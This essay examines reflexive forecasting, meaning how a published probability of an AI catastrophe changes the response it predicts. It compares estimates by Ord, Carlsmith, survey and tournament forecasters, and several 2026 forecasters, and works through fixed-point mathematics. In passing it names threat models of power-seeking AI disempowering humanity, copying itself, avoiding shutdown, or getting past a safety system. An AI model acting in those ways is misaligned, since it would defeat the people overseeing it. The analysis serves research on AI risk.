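# Forecasting AI catastrophe when the forecast changes society's response

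## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. For example, an economist who predicts that a sound bank will fail may start a run that ruins it, while a health ministry that predicts a deadly wave of infection may prevent it by persuading enough people to stay home. Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe are also reflexive because their readers include the people who build, pay for and regulate AI. A high estimate can reduce the danger by moving those people to pass laws, fund safety research or hold back development. It can also increase the danger by convincing them that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing to build. Unless the forecaster has accounted for these reactions, the published estimate is the probability of catastrophe if nobody reads the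 forecast.

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that the companies were “racing straight to self-improving superintelligence”, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and keeps improving itself. *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (South First, 2026) takes its headline from his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

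The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and had more than 150 million views two days after they appeared (Forlini, 2026). Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the posts with Jan Leike's “nearly identical” resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million in its first two days. By the end of the week, a growing number of US lawmakers wanted new rules for AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

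Suppose a warning like Coxon's works. Governments agree to slow the most dangerous development, researchers get the time they need, and humanity is still here in 2036. Hubinger's estimate will then look exaggerated to anyone who has forgotten how people responded to it, and no one will be able to tell from the outcome alone whether he was wrong all along. His forecast is even harder to judge because he already considered survival the more likely outcome.

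### From Venn to Popper

The English logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century, using life insurance as an example. Suppose, he wrote, that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). An insurer could charge each group its own rate and be right on average, until the English people with consumption saw the tables. They would then all sign up as consumptives to get the lower rate. The English group would lose its safest members and die faster than its table predicted. Venn called such cases “suicidal prophecies”, meaning conclusions that would be certain to hold if not for the prophecy's effect on the people it concerns.

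In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, Venn turned the same thought against a hope he found in John Stuart Mill, that a science of human nature might one day predict conduct as astronomy predicts the positions of the planets. Publishing a prediction about people almost certainly affects their behavior, whereas publishing the Nautical Almanack, a yearly table of planetary positions, does not affect the planets. For Venn, the problem starts when the people concerned hear the prediction. He set aside the debate over free will and did not dispute that an observer could foresee what people will do. The observer may even know how they would react to the prediction, and may share it privately with a friend.

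Venn's example was the prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will perish. The people repent and the city survives, so the announcement turns out false. But had Jonah foreseen the repentance and announced that the city would survive, the people might never have repented, and that announcement would have been false too. Accounting for the reaction in advance doesn't solve the problem, because people also react to the corrected announcement. Venn allowed that Jonah could make a "hypothetical statement" that provided for either alternative, whereas an unconditional statement always risks making itself false.

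Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, went further in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. The blog post *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) describes him as arguing that economic samples were too small and too mixed to support any induction, and as contradicting himself along the way. His more lasting argument was about foresight, which he illustrated with a scene from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing London on the Dover train with Professor Moriarty behind him. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty can catch him there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But Moriarty is as clever as Holmes, so he works this out and stops at the same station. Holmes foresees that too and stays on to Dover, Moriarty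 foresees that, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought that adding more people made the problem worse. He retold the chase in a 1935 article on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium.

Morgenstern's regress concerns agents who foresee one another, like Holmes and Moriarty on the train, neither of whom publishes a forecast. It applies to forecasting only if the forecaster takes Holmes's role and the public takes Moriarty's, so that the public reacts to the forecast, the forecaster revises it, and the public reacts to the revision. The analogy is loose because Holmes and Moriarty have only two places to get off, and each guess about the other completely reverses the best choice. A public that reads of a 10 percent chance of disaster may reduce that chance only slightly, and a forecaster can allow for that. In 1954, economists answered Morgenstern with a proof that, under certain conditions,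 some published forecast remains correct after the public reacts to it.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made a more modest claim, and for AI forecasts a more useful one, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He wrote that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit, but that Karl Marx's prediction of concentrating wealth and growing misery among the masses did influence events. Socialists preached it, and workers who heard them organised and bargained collectively, which slowed the development Marx had predicted, if it did not stop it. Merton explained that every forecast tacitly assumes "other things being equal", and that publishing a forecast breaks this assumption because the forecast itself becomes a new part of the situation.

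This complaint is narrower than Morgenstern's. The broken clause doesn't refute Marx's reasoning about what would have happened if workers had never organised. He may have been wrong about that too, but the history of wages after the unions arrived can't settle it. Merton's argument also explains why AI differs so much from the comet. An extinction caused by AI would result from the work of particular companies, and people at those companies read the forecasts. Coxon addressed part of his message to them directly.

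Merton's better-known essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), describes the opposite effect. Depositors hear a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent, rush to withdraw their savings, and make it insolvent. *Reflexive Measurement* (Michelson, 2023) still treats the bank run as the canonical example. Merton's definition required the prophecy to begin as a false belief about the situation, which then provokes the conduct that makes it true. So if two countries were going to race for advanced AI anyway, a forecast of the race did not fulfil itself merely because it came first. The term "self-fulfilling" is now used more loosely, for any forecast whose publication makes the predicted event more likely. A self-defeating forecast, Venn's "suicidal prophecy", is one whose publication makes the event less likely.

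In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed the name “Oedipus effect” for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, whether it helps to bring the event about or to prevent it. In the legend, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads the father to abandon him, so Oedipus does not recognise his father when he later kills him. Popper's own example was a forecast that defeats itself. If everyone in the market hears that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they sell on the third day, and the fall comes early. These traders are the same kind of people as the depositors in a bank run and have the same motive, but the depositors fulfil a forecast and the traders undo one, so knowing that an audience believes a forecast is not enough to tell whether it will fulfil or defeat it.

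### How strong the effect has to be

When philosophers of science took up the subject in the 1960s and 1970s, they mostly asked when publishing a prediction makes it true or false. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026) quotes a stock example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. Growers believe the forecast and turn their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

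That framing works for wheat but not for catastrophe. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) draws a distinction that explains why. A prediction is *strongly* reflexive if disseminating it in a certain way is enough to change whether it comes true. It is *weakly* reflexive if disseminating it is enough to change the probability of the predicted event. Every strongly reflexive prediction is also weakly reflexive, but the reverse does not hold, and weak reflexivity comes in degrees.

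Kopec's example is an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Then a respected analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, which leads 18 people who had not meant to vote to vote for him. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten coins. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1 percent to about 99.9 percent, so the prediction clearly helped to fulfil itself. Yet it is not strongly reflexive. Jones might have won without the broadcast and might still lose after it, so the broadcast was not sufficient to switch the result. Kopec concluded that the strong definition excludes any prediction whose truth depends even slightly on chance, and so is unlikely to cover anything in the social sciences.

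A probability of catastrophe describes an outcome that depends on chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12 percent if no estimate is published and 9 percent if one is. Most futures without a published estimate would be safe anyway, and some with one would still end badly, so publication is not sufficient to determine the outcome and the strong definition does not apply. But if the catastrophe is extinction, the three-point reduction saves about 240 million lives in expectation, in a world of eight billion people. Only the weak definition covers such a change, and "reflexive" is used in that sense below.

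A self-defeating forecast can still be accurate. With the same figures, a forecaster who published 12 percent, and so lowered the true chance to 9 percent, would be off by three points. A forecaster who anticipated the response and published 9 percent would be exactly right, provided that publishing 9 drew the same response as publishing 12. Both forecasts would be self-defeating, because publishing either one would make the catastrophe less likely. Much of the disagreement over how to publish such numbers comes from confusing a forecast's effect on the danger with its accuracy.

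The same claim can have a strong effect or hardly any, depending on what Kopec calls its "mode of dissemination". Michelson's example is a warning of a bank run, which has far more effect on the front page of a national newspaper than on that of a student paper. The resignations at the AI companies are close to a natural experiment in this, because much the same message drew one million views in February and more than a hundred million in September, an audience nobody had predicted. A forecaster who wants to allow for the public's response has to guess the size of the audience.

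Harel objects that definitions of this sort leave out what is essential to a self-fulfilling prediction, which is that people form a belief because of the prediction's content and then act on that belief. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because the topic is fashionable, without any view on whether it is true, and their coverage brings the total up to the predicted figure. The usual definition counts this prediction as self-fulfilling, even though the case lacks the element Harel considers essential.

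Something like the case of Harel's editors may have occurred in September 2026. Lichtenberg attributes part of Coxon's reach to existing anger. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents did not think it was good to build data centers rapidly. He also points to "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A politician who backs a pause on AI because voters resent their electricity bills is using the warning as an opportunity rather than acting on a belief in extinction. Kopec's broader definition is better for estimating the danger, since a law's effect on the probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on why it was passed. Harel's distinction matters for predicting the response. If people act because they believe the estimate, they should do more when it is higher, but those who act because they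 dislike data centers may do the same whether it is 2 percent or 20.

### Warnings and predictions

A prediction describes what will happen, while a warning describes what will happen unless people act. The same words can be used for both. In the biblical story, Jonah announced that Nineveh would be overthrown without saying "unless", but its people took the announcement as a warning.

Coxon's posts were a warning in this sense. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, he called for a coordinated slowdown and said that preventing a global race might require costly measures, including “a temporary ban on improving model capabilities”. Hubinger's sentence is harder to classify. “Greater than 10 percent within the next decade” is worded as an unconditional prediction, but he may have meant the chance if things go on as they are. In that case the figure is a conditional forecast, the probability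 of an event given a particular response from governments, companies and the public, and a strict treaty in 2027 would make it out of date but not mistaken. Or he may have meant an all-things-considered forecast, which takes every expected response into account. Then his figure already included some chance that a colleague would raise the alarm and that politicians would listen, and he should have changed it that week only to the extent that events surprised him.

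Readers who mistake a warning for an all-things-considered forecast will think the danger is greater than the forecaster does. Readers who make the opposite mistake will lower the forecaster's number because they expect people to respond to the danger, even though the forecaster has already accounted for that response.

Warnings and predictions are also tested differently. If the catastrophe never comes, that counts against a confident prediction of it whatever people did in the meantime, but against a warning only to the extent that they did nothing. People nearly always do something, so warnings are hard to refute. This is a real weakness, and critics of AI warnings can fairly raise it. Kopec shows that publishing a prediction can weaken, strengthen or even reverse the evidence that the outcome provides about the theory behind the prediction.

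Venn also worried that predictions could encourage fatalism. Statistics of his day showed about 250 suicides a year in London, and some writers went from saying that 250 people *will* kill themselves next year to saying that they *must*, and then concluded that nobody's efforts made any difference. Venn explained how they avoided seeing the error. When such people consider a few individuals acting otherwise, they allow the possibility but call the effect too small to matter. When they consider a great many acting otherwise, the effect would plainly be large, so they dismiss the possibility as contrary to fact. Coxon asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and that reasoning also confuses *will* with *must*. A bare prediction of catastrophe, however accurate, can encourage this reasoning.

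There are four main positions on what a forecaster should publish. The first is a single probability that already accounts for what people will do, including how they will respond to the forecast. The second is a separate probability for each possible response, such as one if no new law passes and one if the major powers agree to slow down, so that a government can see how much its own choice would change the risk. The third, more radical position is that the forecaster should predict the disaster outright in order to prevent it, because people act only on a catastrophe they believe is coming. The fourth is to give policymakers scenarios without probabilities, because no number deserves much trust when so much depends on what those policymakers decide.

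## What published estimates of AI catastrophe assume about society's response

Few forecasters behind the best-known estimates of AI catastrophe explicitly state what they assumed about society's response. Sometimes the surrounding text makes the assumption clear, sometimes readers have to infer it from how the forecaster arrived at the number, and sometimes they can't tell. The assumption matters because a 10 percent estimate that already accounts for a decade of new laws and safety research implies a more dangerous technology than a 10 percent estimate that accounts for none.

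### Estimates from 2020 to 2023

Among the early forecasters, the philosopher Toby Ord is the clearest about the response he assumes. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within the next century at one in ten. He wrote that his estimates already allow for the serious efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He also indicated roughly how much these efforts lower the total risk. He estimated the risk from all threats together at one in six, the odds of Russian roulette, and compared humanity to a player who is heading for the game with two bullets in the gun and will probably take one out in time. This implies that the expected response halves the total risk, from about one in three. Ord gave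 no separate business-as-usual figure for AI, but if the response halved that risk too, his one in ten would have been one in five without it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) includes society's response in a chain of premises. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, and Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities to estimate the risk by 2070. He gave 65 percent to it becoming possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan, and 80 percent to strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave 40 percent to it being much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. He gave 65 percent to some deployed systems seeking power with serious effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage. These four probabilities multiply to about 14 percent,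 the figure Rose Hadshar uses to compare Carlsmith's work with a later forecasting tournament. Carlsmith gave 40 percent to the power-seeking growing until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe, which brings the total to about 5 percent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

An emergency response would mainly affect the fifth premise, that AI systems which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith thought they would more likely than not stop short of that, partly because people would notice the damage and correct course. But a licensing law passed years before any accident would affect the second or fourth premise, because it would change what companies want to build and what they may deploy. The overall estimate includes society's response, but spread over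 several premises, so a reader can't remove it to see what the risk would be without it.

Surveys of AI researchers leave society's response unspecified. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 researchers in late 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), still treated it as the most recent large survey in early 2026. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question's wording included nothing about laws, safety work or a slowdown. One respondent may have expected a strict treaty and another may have imagined today's rules continuing forever, and the median combines their answers.

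Changing the wording of the question could double the median estimate. Grace and colleagues asked a different set of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. The median was 10 percent, even though loss of control is only one way the first event could happen. If researchers can give higher estimates for a narrower event, their estimates probably don't carefully account for future policy either.

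The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Because forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be scored in time, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts.

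These were all-things-considered forecasts by default, since the questions asked what would happen without setting any conditions. The participants' written reasons confirm that they considered society's response. Some teams argued that regulation would reduce the risk and that safety research would keep growing. Others argued that regulation would fail and that safety work would remain underfunded because each country or company would leave it to others. The organisers never asked for separate estimates with and without regulation, so there is no figure for either case.

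### A ban as one of four routes to survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a separate probability to one response by society, a ban on research. They describe four ways humanity could survive and estimate how likely each is to fail. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so. In the other two, extremely powerful AI is built, but humanity survives because the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy us (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that would (oversight).

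Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. "P(doom)" is the common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Cappelen and colleagues calculate it like this:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

The four routes need not be independent, because the chance of each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. A forecaster who gives each route an even chance gets a 6.25 percent chance of doom (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). "Doom" here covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the power to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years.

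Cappelen and colleagues calculated P(doom) for several imaginary forecasters, five of whom appear below. The last column, which is added to their figures here, shows each P(doom) divided by the chance that the ban fails. This gives the risk if a ban were impossible and the other three factors stayed the same.

| Imaginary forecaster | Chance that each route works (technical plateau, ban, alignment, oversight) | P(doom) | P(doom) with no ban possible |
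|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The cultural plateau fan's 48 percent is a good example of how much a headline number can hide. A government that has already ruled out a ban should read it as 68 percent. Yet removing the ban does little to bring the forecasters together. The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's with the ban and 729 times without it, because they also disagree about the other three routes and the disagreements multiply. Smaller doubts compound as well. Someone who gives each route between 5 and 25 percent ends up with a P(doom) anywhere from 32 to 81 percent. (Cappelen and colleagues print 24 percent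 for the lower end, which doesn't follow from their inputs.)

Cappelen and colleagues use the model to argue that the risk is hard to dismiss. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving us. That leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI, so keeping P(doom) below 5 percent requires more than 75 percent confidence in alignment or oversight. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on a horizon of thousands of years. A ban counts only if it lasts that long, and they concede that none of their precedents, such as the retreat from nuclear power after reactor accidents, has lasted nearly that long.

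Even with a zero in the ban column, society could respond in other ways. Money for safety research would raise the chances of alignment and oversight, so society's response affects at least three of the four factors. It can also raise one factor while lowering another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

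Their first obstacle to a ban is that the world does not agree that AI is an existential threat. If many people believed a P(doom) estimate, that obstacle would weaken, a ban would become more likely, and the correct P(doom) would fall. The model includes society's response to the danger but omits this response to the estimate itself.

### The forecasts of autumn 2026

Hubinger's figure of "more than 10 percent", which reached the public in September 2026, came with much less explanation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports him adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve it. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that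 improve themselves. In these remarks he explained where he thinks the danger comes from and how far safety research has got, but not what he expects governments to do. Most of the numbers then in circulation, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave as 10 percent, 20 percent and "sometimes far higher", also came without any stated expectation about governments.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but he gave no number that month. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that by November Christiano was predicting that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better. That is closer to a conditional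 forecast, since a pause would change the pace.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest timeline gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They brought their forecasts forward on 10 November in response to METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate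 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but they don't repeat the condition there, so the reader has to assume it still applies.

This is a forecast of capability, not of catastrophe. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a forecaster also needs the chance that no slowdown happens and the chance that such an AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Lifland and colleagues worry that it could cause one, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. In the same post, they try to make a slowdown more likely by calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, the forecast's assumption of no slowdown would no longer hold.

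Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attaches a similar condition to his forecast. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". He adds that the timelines get longer if the labs or governments limit the pace. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, left the response open in another way, by including separate "race" and "slowdown" endings.

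| Source | Date | Event | Horizon | Number | Response assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | 10% | Stated: counts the efforts he expects |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Implied: spread over several premises |
| Tournament (Hadshar) | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | Implied: teams argued about regulation |
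| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 5% | Silent |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2025 | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | 0.01% to 65.6% | Stated: a ban has its own probability |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Silent |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (a capability) | End of 2027 | "Likely" | Stated: no substantial deliberate slowdown |

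### Whether the assumed response explains the spread

Whether forecasters counted society's response probably explains only a small part of their disagreement. Ord's two bullets suggest that counting it changes the estimate by a factor of about two, at least for him, and the published estimates differ by far more than that. A note beside each number saying whether it counts the response would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved. Other columns of the table can explain more of the difference. For instance, if Hubinger's 10 percent per decade held for every decade of Ord's century, the risk over the whole century would be about 65 percent.

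The best evidence comes from a study in which everyone forecast the same event by the same date. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through referrals from the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

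The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. They also had participants look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

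Suppose both groups agreed on how dangerous AI would be if society did nothing, and differed only in the response they expected. If the concerned group's 20 percent estimate assumed no useful response, the sceptics would have to expect society to remove 99.4 percent of the danger to reach their estimate of 0.12 percent. If the 20 percent already assumed a response that halved the risk, the sceptics would have to expect society to remove 99.7 percent. The reasons the sceptics gave show little sign of that much faith in governments. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments.

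Timing seems to matter much more. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90 percent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 for the concerned.

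Results from the 2022 tournament support the same conclusion. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, so the ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six. With the horizon extended to 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 percent, a ratio of just over two.

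Forecasters in 2026 still disagree about the technology itself. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) responded to the AI Futures update by arguing that METR had measured only the automation of AI research. METR's findings don't cover the further step to AI that beats experts at everything, which might have to wait for data from other fields. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

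Rosenberg and colleagues list how adequately society will respond as one of four key drivers of disagreement about AI risk. The other three are how soon AI will far exceed humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The study did not measure how much each driver contributes, and no participant gave separate estimates for a strong and a weak response. Any such figures would have been rough, because there were 22 participants, half of them chosen through one network.

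Society's response did change some forecasts in the study. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Even on the generous assumption that this attention explained the group's whole fall from 25 to 20 percent, it would account for only about a fifth of the original gap.

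## The case for one probability that already counts the response

A single probability that already counts people's response, including their response to the number itself, answers most readers' question, which is how likely a catastrophe is. A parent, a pension fund or a small country with no say over AI can't choose how the world responds, so a figure that holds only "if no new law is passed" is of limited use to them. Anyone can also compare the single probability with what happens, without first arguing about whether a condition was met.

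People already cope with forecasts that take their response into account. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues for a different position but gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah. Forecasters usually expect his team, Liverpool, to win, but he doesn't conclude that he needn't score, because he knows they assume he will try. A government could read a 10 percent estimate the same way, as the risk that remains if it does roughly what the forecaster expects.

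Venn and Morgenstern had raised the problem that people react to the corrected forecast too. Two papers published in 1954 showed that a forecaster can often overcome this problem.

### The proofs of 1954

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true. They studied the price of a commodity, while Herbert Simon studied election polls that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. The same mathematics applies to both cases and to a probability of catastrophe.

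Let P be the published probability, and let the reaction function R(P) be the true probability once people have read P and reacted to it. A published forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which makes P a fixed point of R.

Suppose that the true risk is R(P) = 0.30 − 0.5P when the published forecast is P. If the forecast is zero, people do nothing and the risk is 30 percent. Each 10 points added to the forecast prompts enough caution to lower the true risk by 5 points. A forecaster who ignores this reaction publishes 30 percent, and the true risk falls to 15 percent. One who corrects for it by publishing 15 percent is also wrong, because readers take less care and the risk rises to 22.5 percent. But a forecaster who publishes 20 percent is right, since 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. That forecast lowers the risk by 10 points, and the published number already includes the reduction.

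Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that some correct forecast exists whenever R is bounded and continuous. R is bounded because a probability always lies between 0 and 1, and it is continuous if a tiny change in the published number never makes the true one jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The published probability runs along the bottom of the square and the true probability up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve for R runs from the left edge to the right edge, and anyone drawing it must touch or cross the diagonal unless they lift the pencil or leave the square. In algebra, R(P) − P is zero or more when P is 0 and zero or less when P is 1, so it must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

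On this account, Jonah's trouble was that he could choose only between announcing "the city will perish" and "the city will survive". Using probabilities would have given him a range of forecasts between the two.

A forecaster who knows R can publish a correct forecast the first time by solving P = R(P). Correcting the forecast repeatedly would also work in the example, where the sequence runs 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and on towards 20. Roger Buck thought the theorem relied on such repeated corrections, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. The proof doesn't require the sequence to converge. Suppose people react more sharply, so that R(P) = 0.45 − 1.25P until the risk reaches zero. Starting from 30 percent, the corrections go to 7.5, 35.6, 0.5 and 44.4, and end up alternating between 0 and 45 forever, but 20 percent is still a correct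 forecast.

### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster who doesn't know R gets no help from the theorem. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that knowing R includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the first example, suppose readers are half as responsive as the forecaster thought, so that R(P) = 0.30 − 0.25P. Publishing 20 percent then leaves a true risk of 25 percent, and the correct forecast was 24 percent. If they are twice as responsive, publishing 20 percent leaves a risk of 10 percent, and the correct forecast was 15 percent. These errors aren't enormous, but an AI forecaster who knew R to within a factor of two would be doing far better than anyone does now.

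Learning R from experience is hard. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, considers an election market that gives outcome A an 85 percent chance just before outcome B happens. The market may have been wrong, or its forecast may have made A's supporters complacent and motivated B's. Distinguishing these explanations would require seeing the same election without the forecast. The problem is worse for AI because estimates of catastrophe have been public for years and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

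Palacio-Vera offers a partial solution. His model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of people are hermits and a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is also possible, even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. This works because people revise their expectations after each mistaken forecast, so it could help with repeated forecasts, such as yearly forecasts of AI accidents, but hardly at all with a forecast of extinction.

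The forecaster may not even know whether R slopes down or up. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of advanced AI can speed development by attracting money and talent, or slow it by discouraging investment. They compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, which the industry turned into a target. Suppose that warnings mainly feed a race, and that R(P) = 0.10 + 0.5P. The correct forecast is again 20 percent. So the same forecast can be correct whether publishing it lowers the risk from 30 percent or raises it from 10 percent, where the starting figure is the risk if people had read that there was no danger. Neither a reader nor a forecaster deciding whether to publish can tell from the number alone which case applies.

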